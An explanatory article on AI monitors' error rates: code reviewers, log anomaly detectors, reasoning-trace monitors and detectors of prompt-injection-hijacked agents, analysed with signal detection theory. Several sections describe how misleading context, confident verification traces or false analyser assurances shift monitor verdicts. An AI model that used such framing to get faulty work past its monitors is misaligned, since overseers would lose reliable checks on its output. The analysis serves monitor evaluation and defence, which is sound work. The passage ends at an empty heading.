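# How the Inspected System Changes an AI Monitor's Error Rates

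## What a monitor's error rates measure

An AI monitor is an AI system that inspects an artifact, such as a code change, computer logs or another model's written reasoning, and either flags it as faulty or lets it pass. Organisations use monitors because they have more material than people can read. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

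A monitor can flag something sound or pass something faulty, and developers usually publish a rate for each mistake. Both rates depend on what the monitor was reading during the test as well as on the monitor itself.

### Three kinds of monitor

A code reviewer should flag a proposed change to a program if it pastes a website visitor's input straight into a database command, because an attacker could type in a command of their own. The reviewer should let the change pass if it first removes anything the database could execute from the input.

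A log anomaly detector reads the records that running software writes about itself. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, defines the task as identifying unexpected or undesired system behaviour, which may point to a fault or a misconfiguration. On a login server, the detector should flag hundreds of password attempts made at exact ten-second intervals from a rotating set of addresses, but not an employee who mistypes a password twice.

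A reasoning-trace monitor reads the chain of thought that a model writes before or alongside its answer. For some test cases in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a misleading hint to a question. They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly without the hint but gave the hinted wrong answer with it. The monitor should flag traces in which the model bends its argument towards the hint and pass traces in which it works through the problem.

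### Two errors and a threshold

Suppose a code reviewer reads 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. It flags 80 of the faulty changes and 90 of the 900 sound ones. These counts give four measures.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Sound artifacts flagged ÷ all sound artifacts | 90/900 = 10% | False alarm rate; 1 − specificity |
| False negative rate | Faulty artifacts passed ÷ all faulty artifacts | 20/100 = 20% | Miss rate; 1 − sensitivity; 1 − recall |
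| Prevalence | Faulty artifacts ÷ all artifacts | 100/1,000 = 10% | Base rate |
| Precision | Faulty artifacts flagged ÷ all artifacts flagged | 80/170 = 47% | Positive predictive value |

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of acceptable artifacts that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of defective artifacts that it misses. A monitor with a 10% false positive rate can therefore be wrong about more than half of what it flags, if acceptable artifacts greatly outnumber defective ones.

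Many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an artifact is flagged. Raising the threshold removes both correct and false flags, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. (The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) scores safety instead of suspicion, so a higher threshold means more alarms.) The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, from flagging everything, which misses nothing, to flagging nothing, which raises no false alarms.

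*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports this trade-off at two settings of one monitor. The paper studies AI agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail or banking software. An attacker can hijack these agents by planting instructions in what a tool returns. The monitor, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions pursues a goal the user did not set. It caught 76.9% of the attacked traces and flagged 17.3% of the sound ones under a stricter threshold, compared with 84.7% and 22.1% under its own looser decision rule.

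Some monitors give a verdict with no score, so operators trade misses against false alarms by changing the instructions rather than a threshold. Trębacz and colleagues did this with their code reviewer by changing its guidelines from reporting only certain and critical problems to "share as many findings as possible". Yang and colleagues found that asking monitors to quote evidence for a flag reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. Across the 22 models they tested, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). This correlation is only a rough guide to the effect of moving one monitor's threshold, because it compares different models, some of which did worse than others on both errors.

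### A reported rate is an average over a mix

Test sets contain easy and hard artifacts, and a single published rate averages over them. If the artifacts fall into classes, then:

overall rate = sum over classes of (share of each class × rate in that class)

The shares are fractions of the sound artifacts for the false positive rate and of the faulty artifacts for the false negative rate.

A code-review monitor might wrongly flag 4% of sound short changes and 20% of sound long ones. Suppose two teams run this monitor at the same threshold. In the first team, three quarters of the sound changes are short, so the overall false positive rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. In the second, three quarters are long, so the rate is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 20% = 16%. If the second team relied on the first team's figure, it would get twice as many false alarms as it had planned for.

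The formula does not explain why the rates differ between classes. In one class, the monitor may be worse at telling sound artifacts from faulty ones (poorer discrimination), or it may require a different level of suspicion before flagging an artifact (a shifted criterion).

One of the simpler detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested is a statistical model that counts tool calls and measures features such as the length of a trace. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary sound traces and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are sound traces that are difficult to tell from attacks. The test pool held 600 ordinary sound traces and 225 hard negatives, so the overall false positive rate was 19.2%. Someone deploying the detector can expect that rate only if their own traffic contains the two kinds of trace in the same proportions.

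A false negative rate is also an average over easier and harder cases. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) gave language models 75 login scenarios to classify. The best model missed 11.8% of the anomalous scenarios overall, but 20% of the 20 borderline ones, where the suspicious behaviour was less obvious. These percentages imply that there were 51 anomalous scenarios, and that the model missed four of the borderline ones and two of the other 31 (about 6%). Against an attacker who produced only borderline behaviour, the relevant rate would be 20%. The counts are so small that one more miss in either group would shift these rates noticeably.

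Changing another part of an experiment can also change the set of sound artifacts. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a monitor read reasoning traces and judged whether a nudge had influenced the model. It passed 97% to 99.8% of traces written without any nudge. When the experimenters told the model outright to follow the nudge, the only sound traces left were those in which the model declined. Those traces still recounted the instruction, and the monitor counted that as influence. In one setting, explicit instruction raised the detection rate by 11 points, but the monitor also wrongly flagged more of the sound traces, so the product of the detection rate and the share of sound traces passed rose only from 0.486 to 0.496.

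### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later writers called this spectrum bias. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer "spectrum effect" because they regard variation in test performance between groups of patients as inherent in testing.

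They explain that many conditions range from clearly absent to clearly present. A test measures the underlying trait with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. A study that compares the plainly ill with the plainly healthy includes few such people, so the test looks accurate. A pregnancy test would seem more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only days pregnant.

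Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, in the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms have the infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected based on the first study's figures, and a 50% chance based on the second's.

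Those numbers are invented, but the pattern appears in practice. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a large sample of studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence was associated with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. One possible explanation is that when disease is common among the people tested, doctors have often already selected those with symptoms or risk factors. The test then detects a larger share of the ill because their disease is more obvious, and wrongly flags a larger share of the healthy because they look less healthy than average.

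For monitors, the borderline logins correspond fairly directly to early disease, and the hard negatives to healthy patients with suspicious symptoms. An operator also cannot assume that the two error rates will stay the same when faults become rarer or more common, because the kind of fault may change too.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even if both error rates did hold still, prevalence would decide how much a flag is worth:

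precision = (prevalence × detection rate) ÷ (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

A monitor's detection rate is one minus its false negative rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' theorem to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

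Axelsson imagined a small installation that generates a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, a rate that would look superb in most test reports, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are true. Better detection cannot raise that 2%, since the detector already catches every intrusion. Missing some intrusions also has little effect on precision, the share of alarms that are true. At the lower false positive rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected a security officer facing mostly false alarms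 to start ignoring alarms, but the evidence for this came from power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. On one set of recorded agent runs, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked traces and 17.3% of sound ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 9.6%. In 1,000 sessions, it would catch 18 of 20 hijackings and raise about 170 false alarms. Precision also depends on the mix of sound traces. At the same 2% prevalence, the simpler statistical detector's precision is 11.7% if all the sound traces are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives.

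The rate of faults depends on the setting and is often unknown. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that anomalies make up 2.93% of sessions in HDFS and 10.11% of 100-line windows in BGL, two standard log datasets. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict misbehaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are bad, and calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of them with a precision of at least 70%. By the formula above, a monitor that catches exactly 75% can meet that standard only if it flags no more than about 2.8% of sound cases.

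The false positive rate may be far lower in live use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. Even if all of those alerts were false, the false positive rate at that severity would be roughly one in 10,000 or less. The number of alerts does not show how many faults the monitor missed.

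### Artifact, context and monitor

A monitor's error rate can change because of the artifact, the context supplied with it, or the monitor itself. Properties of the artifact include its length, language, age and who or what wrote it. Context is whatever else the monitor receives, such as the rest of the codebase. The monitor's properties include the underlying model, its training, its instructions and how long it may reason before answering.

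Trębacz and colleagues report effects of all three. For context, GPT-5 caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. For the artifact, their trained reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by OpenAI's Codex. For the monitor, cutting the reviewer's thinking budget lowered the share of bugs it found, and the drop was steeper on Codex's code. Their headline comparison is harder to interpret because the newer model that beat GPT-5 on both precision and recall also had special scaffolding and repository access.

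Abbasi and colleagues come closer to changing one thing at a time. When they changed only the context, by hiding the names of the tools an agent had called, the chance that AlignmentCheck scored a random attacked trace above a random sound one fell from 86% to 77%. They also ran AlignmentCheck's prompt on two language models and two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDrift.

| Model running the monitor | Traces | False negative rate | False positive rate |
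|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 15.3% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 12.6% | 31.3% |

On AgentDojo, the monitor running on Claude raises less than a quarter as many false alarms as the one running on Llama, but on AgentDrift it raises more. Which monitor has the lower false positive rate therefore depends on the traces. The mix of traces may explain part of the difference between benchmarks, since hard negatives make up 27% of the sound traces in the AgentDrift test. The pairing of monitor and artifact may also contribute. A Llama 3.3 model wrote the AgentDrift traces, and Abbasi and colleagues suggest that this familiarity helps the Llama monitor there, although Claude and Llama also differ in general ability.

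## Poorer discrimination and a shifted cut-off

When a code reviewer wrongly flags more long changes than short ones, the remedy depends on the cause. If length makes both sound and faulty code look more suspicious, a higher threshold for long changes brings both error rates back to their level on short ones. If length makes sound code harder to tell from faulty code, no threshold can bring both rates back to that level.

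Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates poorer discrimination from a shifted cut-off. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a work shift goes on. This is usually because they become more reluctant to call an item faulty, not because they become worse at telling faulty items from good ones, and a remedy for one problem would not work on the other.

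### Discrimination (d') and criterion (c)

The theory assumes that a monitor places every artifact somewhere on a scale of suspicion and flags those above a cut-off. The scores of sound artifacts form one bell curve on this scale, and the scores of faulty artifacts form another, usually higher up. Two formulas recover the layout from the monitor's error rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

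H is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. The function z(p) gives the point on the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.01) is about −2.33.

Discrimination, d', is the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the monitor flags sound and faulty artifacts equally often. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two means. When c is zero, the monitor misses faulty artifacts at the same rate as it wrongly flags sound ones. It leans towards passing artifacts when c is positive and towards flagging them when c is negative.

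Both formulas assume that each group's scores are normally distributed and that the two distributions have the same standard deviation (the equal-variance assumption).

A single accuracy figure does not separate the effects of d' and c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models with balanced accuracies of 65% and 64% on a test of when to call an external tool. Gemma 2 9B rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it in most cases, including many where it should not. The two models separate the cases about equally well but err in opposite directions.

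### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores for sound artifacts have a mean of 0, its scores for faulty ones have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2.33, it flags 1% of the sound artifacts and misses 25% of the faulty ones. The table shows what happens when it reads other classes of artifact.

| Case | Sound mean | Faulty mean | Threshold | False positives | Misses | d' | c |
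|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 3 | 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Both groups rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 | 9.2% | 4.7% | 3.0 | −0.17 |
| Both rise, threshold raised by 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.33 | 1% | 25% | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Faulty mean falls to 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 1% | 80% | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Faulty mean falls, threshold lowered | 0 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 20% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Only the sound mean rises | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 9.2% | 25% | 2.0 | 0.33 |

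When both groups' scores rise by 1, the false positive rate increases ninefold, but the monitor separates sound from faulty cases as well as before. Raising the threshold by 1 restores both original rates.

When the faulty mean falls to 1.5, the miss rate rises to 80% but the false positive rate stays at 1%, so an operator who watches only false alarms would not notice the change. Lowering the threshold to 0.83 brings the miss rate back to 25%, but the monitor then flags 20% of sound artifacts. No threshold gives both a 1% false positive rate and a 25% miss rate, because the two curves now overlap too much.

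In the last row, only the sound artifacts look more suspicious, as with the "hard negatives" in Abbasi and colleagues' test of hijacked agents. The false positive rate rises to 9.2%, the same as when both groups look more suspicious. Raising the threshold to 3.33 would reverse this increase, but in this case it would also raise the miss rate from 25% to 63%. An operator therefore needs both the false positive rate and the miss rate to tell the two cases apart. By the formula, the d' of Abbasi and colleagues' statistical detector is about 0.9 lower when the sound traces are all hard negatives than when they are all ordinary, whatever share of attacks it catches.

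### Where the two measures mislead

In the example, c rises from 0.83 to 1.58 when the faulty mean falls, even though the threshold stays the same. This is because c measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the groups, and that midpoint has moved. A higher c on one class of artifact therefore does not prove that the monitor applies a stricter standard there. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that a criterion calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks have no common zero.

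The equal-variance assumption can also fail. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it on three small language models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its answer as the score. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. The scores of correct answers, which served as the signal, always varied more than those of wrong answers, and in some conditions nearly twice as much.

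When the two sets of scores have unequal spreads, d' depends on the threshold. If the faulty scores in the worked example had a standard deviation of 2, the formula would give a d' of 2.67 at a threshold of 2.33 and 2.17 at a threshold of 1.33. Someone comparing the two settings would report a loss of discrimination even though only the threshold had changed. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that it is impossible to tell from yes-or-no answers whether the two spreads are equal. Checking this requires graded scores, which a verdict-only monitor does not supply.

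Discrimination can even be negative, meaning that the monitor flags sound artifacts more often than faulty ones. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. In one experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but among chat messages, it attributed human-written ones to AI more often than AI-written ones. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because it would not change how the model ranks the texts.

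### Traces that describe careful checking

An AI agent often hands over its work with a procedural trace, a written account of the steps it claims to have taken. The trace could make a monitor too trusting, or it could give the monitor more claims to doubt. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested which happens by changing the trace while keeping the work and the evidence the same.

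The 19 tasks are based on restaurant reviews from Yelp. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and sets requirements for budget, food and service. The monitor receives four restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, which it must accept or reject. The assistant recommends Le Sel in the sound version and Chateau West in the faulty one. Chateau West is too expensive, and a reviewer in one of the excerpts complains about an $80 meal for two there. Every faulty recommendation breaks exactly one requirement, and the monitor always receives the evidence against it.

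Five language models judged both versions of every task three times, with four levels of trace and two ways of presenting the reviews. This produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table gives the pooled results for reviews that did not name the restaurant they described.

| Trace | Faulty work rejected | Sound work rejected | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
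| Concise: a four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed: a check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Flawed verification: also claims to have re-checked the requirement that the faulty version breaks | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The monitors rejected faulty recommendations even when the trace contained a false claim to have verified the broken requirement, and they named the requirement at fault in 98% of all correct rejections. But the traces led them to reject more sound recommendations, raising the false positive rate from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, detailed traces would prevent about seven misses and add about 105 false alarms.

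Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the criterion but left discrimination (d') unchanged. The evidence for more false alarms is strong. The evidence that d' held steady is much weaker, because the monitors missed almost nothing, and when the detection rate is near 100%, tiny changes in it produce large changes in d'. For example, the rounded rates in the first row, 99% detection and 39% false alarms, give a d' of 2.61, while the published figure is 2.42. The unrounded detection rate was 98.6%, which accounts for most of the gap.

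The rest comes from a correction. Because z is infinite at a detection rate of exactly 100%, Chen and colleagues added half a case each to the hits and false alarms, and one case to each total, before calculating the rates. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, found in simulations that this method is less biased than the main alternative but always underestimates d'. Each row includes about 285 judgments of faulty work, so the correction turns a perfect score into 99.8%. A single miss in the detailed row would have cut its d' from 2.66 to about 2.3. About four fewer misses account for more than half of the change in c between the first and third rows.

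Pooling also hides large differences between the five models. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining results only from subjects with similar discrimination and bias, and these models differed in both.

| Model | Sound work rejected, unlabelled reviews (no trace → flawed verification) | Sound work rejected, labelled reviews (no trace → flawed verification) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
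| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear trend |

For Qwen, the published criterion and false positive rates imply that d' fell from about 2.2 to below 0.7. This looks like the last row of the worked example, where only the sound work becomes more suspicious. But Qwen rejected nearly every faulty recommendation with or without a trace, so its true d' could be much higher than the corrected figure. To settle this, a test would need to include faults that the monitor sometimes misses.

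The labels in the second column of results name the restaurant each review describes. Without them, a monitor cannot tell whether a complaint about prices concerns the recommended restaurant or a rival, so some of its rejections are reasonable caution. About 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting sound work involved this problem. Labelling the reviews eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. False alarms still rose with trace detail in the three open-weight models, and about half of the remaining false alarms occurred because a model treated a requirement as broken when no review confirmed it.

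Ignoring low-confidence rejections could filter out false alarms when Gemma is the monitor, because its stated confidence averaged 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 91 when it correctly accepted it. It would probably help less with Qwen, the model with the most false alarms, whose averages were 94.4 and 94.9.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to claims of verification rather than length, partly because Qwen rejected sound work slightly more often with the detailed trace (98%) than with the longer flawed-verification trace (96%), a difference of one judgment out of 57. The levelling-off in the pooled rates is better evidence, although the detailed trace added both length and claims to the concise one. All 19 tasks come from one domain, and the two steadiest models share a developer, so the study cannot show what makes a monitor resistant. It also leaves open whether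 a confident trace would hide a fault that was hard to find.

### The same code in a different context

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, studied monitors that miss more, so both error rates could rise or fall. They gave eight language models 435 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each. They kept the code the same and varied only the text around it: who had supposedly written the code, how the instructions described the task, and what an earlier security check had supposedly found. Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version.

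The table shows how far the two rates moved, in percentage points, when the alarming version replaced the reassuring one.

| Model | Change of context | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Earlier scan marked the code "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | Same | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| GPT 5.2 | Instructions stress the harm of missed flaws instead of the benefit of clearing safe code | +21.5 | +21.7 |
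| Mistral Small 3 | Author is a new junior developer instead of a principal security engineer | +23.5 | +25.1 |

GPT 5.2 flagged less code after being told that an earlier scan had found it vulnerable, but its detection and false-positive rates still moved together. Across all 48 combinations of model and context, each extra point of detection came with an average of 0.99 points of false positives, and the changes in the two rates had a correlation of 0.965. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. The context changed how likely the models were to call code vulnerable without making them better at recognising vulnerabilities.

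Precision stayed between 49% and 55% throughout, close to the 50% expected from random flagging in a test set where half the functions are vulnerable. A monitor with a precision of 55% and a detection rate of 80% flags about 65% of the repaired functions, which gives a d' of only about 0.4. These models' discrimination was already so low that it could not have fallen much further.

Low discrimination also explains why the two rates moved by equal amounts. When the curves for sound and faulty code nearly coincide, moving the cut-off reclassifies about the same share of each. A stronger monitor would show unequal changes. In the worked example, where d' is 3, the same kind of shift raised detection by 20 points and false positives by only 8.

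False positives rose almost as much as detections, although a closer look at repaired code should not turn up more vulnerabilities. Shahriar and colleagues give this as their reply to the objection that the context is useful information because a junior developer's code may well deserve a closer look. They also examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 flagged only when told that a principal security engineer had written them. All nine count as detections if only the verdict is scored, but the model identified the real flaw in two, was partly right about two more and described a wrong one in the other five.

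The size of the effect depended on the code as well as the context. Some flaws have a recognisable surface pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice in one function. Others, such as a possible division by zero, can only be found by following values through the program. Changing the supposed author moved the detection rate by an average of 17 points for flaws that needed such reasoning and 9 points for those with a surface pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the harder cases lie closer to the models' decision boundary, so a small influence is enough to change the verdict. The exception was instructions that stressed the benefit of clearing safe code, which reduced detection of both kinds by similar amounts.

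An average can also hide changes in opposite directions that offset each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate barely changed with the supposed author's seniority, but it caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was junior and 15 others only when the author was senior.

### False assurances from a code analyser

Notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, are another common kind of context. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that false notes do not uniformly raise or lower a model's tendency to report vulnerabilities. They used eleven model configurations to audit pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, and wrote their own analyser so that they knew which notes were true. They replaced the true warning on some vulnerable functions with a false assurance that the missing safety check was present, and gave some repaired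 functions a false warning that a check was missing.

If false notes only changed a model's willingness to flag code, false assurances and false alarms would move its verdicts towards what they claimed by similar amounts. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. In seven models that they had not used to develop the measure, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by an average of 11 points, but false alarms moved verdicts away from "vulnerable" by 6 points. In four of the seven models, false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 13 to 19 points.

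For example, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. A false alarm about a missing check led the model to the relevant line, where it found the check, while a false assurance gave it no reason to look. When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect a false assurance once it checked.

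For an operator, false assurances resemble the case in the worked example where the faulty mean falls. A claim that a check exists is false only if the code lacks that check, so false claims make faulty code look safer without changing how sound code looks. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed faults but cause more false alarms.

Liu and Gao looked for a better remedy by changing how the model receives the notes. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose the wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%, and it did not reduce the model's accuracy when the notes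 were true. The detection rate of a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, a gain too small to rule out chance.

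## Complexity and length

In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, changing the supposed author affected verdicts most for flaws that a monitor can find only by tracing values through a program. Programmers would call such code complex, but they use that word for several properties, which should affect a monitor's errors differently.

| Property | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | Should rise, because more sound passages could look suspicious | Should rise, because the fault is a smaller part of what the monitor reads |
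| Branching control flow (the routes a program can take through conditions, loops and early exits) | Should rise, because the monitor may combine steps that cannot happen in the same run | Should rise, because the fault may occur on only one of many routes |
| Dependence on code elsewhere | Should rise when the code that prevents a fault is in another file | Should rise when the monitor needs another file to recognise a dangerous operation |
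| Number of separate verdicts | Should rise, because each verdict is another chance of a false alarm | Should fall if one flag is enough to flag the whole artifact |

Long functions usually have more branches than short ones and call more functions defined elsewhere, so a study that compares short code with long code can't isolate the effect of length unless it holds those other properties fixed.

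### Longer functions in MegaVul

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of AI tools for code, found that language models detected vulnerabilities better in longer C and C++ functions. They took real C, C++ and Java functions from the MegaVul dataset and sorted them into four groups by length: 1–29 lines, 30–59, 60–89, and 90 or more. From each group in each language, they sampled 100 vulnerable and 100 non-vulnerable functions and asked six models whether each function contained a vulnerability. The improvement with length in C and C++ is very unlikely to be due to chance (p was below one in a million for both). Wu and colleagues suggest that longer functions give a model more context or more explicit signs of a flaw.

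The score they used was F1, which combines precision and the detection rate in one number. When a test has equal numbers of faulty and sound artifacts, it reduces to:

F1 = 2H ÷ (1 + H + F)

A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate and a false positive rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The six models had an average F1 of 0.648 in C and 0.661 in C++, both slightly worse than flagging everything.

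Wu and colleagues report F1 by length but not the two error rates behind it. Their other figures allow a rough estimate for C. The models caught about 86% of the functions with five common types of flaw, which make up 270 of the 400 vulnerable C functions. Combined with an F1 of 0.648, this implies that the models also flagged about 78% of the sound functions, which gives a d' of only about 0.27.

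With discrimination that low, F1 can rise just because a model flags more code. At a d' of 0.27, a monitor that catches 80% of faulty functions also flags 72% of sound ones, and its F1 is 0.64. If its threshold for flagging drops so that it catches 92%, it flags 87% of sound functions and its F1 rises to 0.66. The 24 scores for C (six models at four lengths) had a standard deviation of 0.027, so an F1 change of this size could explain much of the trend.

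The models may flag long functions more often, which would raise false positives along with detections. This is plausible because the instructions were to answer yes if a function contained "even one vulnerability", and a longer function has more places where a model might see one. The MegaVul result therefore does not show that models distinguish faulty code from sound code better when functions are longer.

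Wu and colleagues also found that the position of the faulty lines within a function did not clearly affect detection. This is some evidence against the idea that models overlook faults in the middle of a long text, but a monitor that flags most functions would show little effect of position anyway. The six models include GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current monitors may behave differently.

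### False alarms across whole projects

Tests on isolated functions leave out most of what makes large software hard to check. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools on complete projects. Five were specialised detectors built around language models, two were general coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6), and four were traditional static analysers. The study measured misses by having the tools search for 265 known vulnerabilities, and false alarms by having them scan 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects.

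Li and colleagues sampled 6,442 warnings from the scans of current projects and judged 5,896, or 92%, to be false. They sorted the false warnings by cause, using categories they had developed by inspecting 355 warnings by hand. The table adds up their counts for all the tools, for those that use language models, and for Claude Code alone.

| Main cause of the false alarm | All tools | Tools using language models | Claude Code |
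|---|---|---|---|
| Treated a harmless operation as relevant to a vulnerability | 3,734 (63%) | 3,008 (75%) | 43 (42%) |
| Did not follow data across functions, files or modules | 861 (15%) | 330 (8%) | 20 (19%) |
| Missed a safeguard, such as a check or a release of memory | 543 (9%) | 362 (9%) | 19 (18%) |
| Followed a route that the program's structure rules out | 401 (7%) | 188 (5%) | 15 (15%) |
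| Followed a route that the program's conditions or values rule out | 247 (4%) | 50 (1%) | 3 (3%) |
| Other | 110 (2%) | 70 (2%) | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 5,896 | 4,008 | 103 |

Branching caused some false alarms. For example, the text editor Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A build contains only one of them, but a language model traced a route through both and reported a fault that could never occur. Still, the two causes involving impossible routes account for only 11% of all false alarms, and 6% of those from tools using language models.

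Mistakes about individual operations were far more common. IRIS, a specialised detector, treated Java's ordinary command for storing a value in a table as a place where an attacker's input could do harm. IRIS running on GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the 4,008 false alarms in the middle column, so that column largely reflects one tool. Impossible routes account for 17% of Claude Code's 103 false alarms.

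The counts probably understate the role of branching. Li and colleagues assigned each false alarm a single cause by checking categories in a fixed order, starting with misidentified operations. If a tool misjudged an operation and also followed an impossible route, only the misjudged operation counted. Codex did most of the sorting, and people who checked 425 of its labels agreed with 88%.

Li and colleagues report the false discovery rate (the share of warnings that are false, or one minus precision), not the false positive rate. In C and C++, it was 9% for Codex and 74% for Claude Code. In Java, it was 32% for Codex and 82% for Claude Code. Codex also judged which warnings were false, including its own, which may have biased the results in its favor, although people agreed with 94% of the 621 verdicts they checked.

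Calculating a false positive rate also requires a count of the sound code that each tool passed. The 24 projects contain about 25 million lines, so Claude Code raised roughly one false alarm per 250,000 lines, even though about four fifths of its warnings were false. The table cannot show that a tool is more likely to flag sound code when it has many branches, because the table does not include how much heavily branched code the tools correctly passed.

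### Why the agents missed faults in large files

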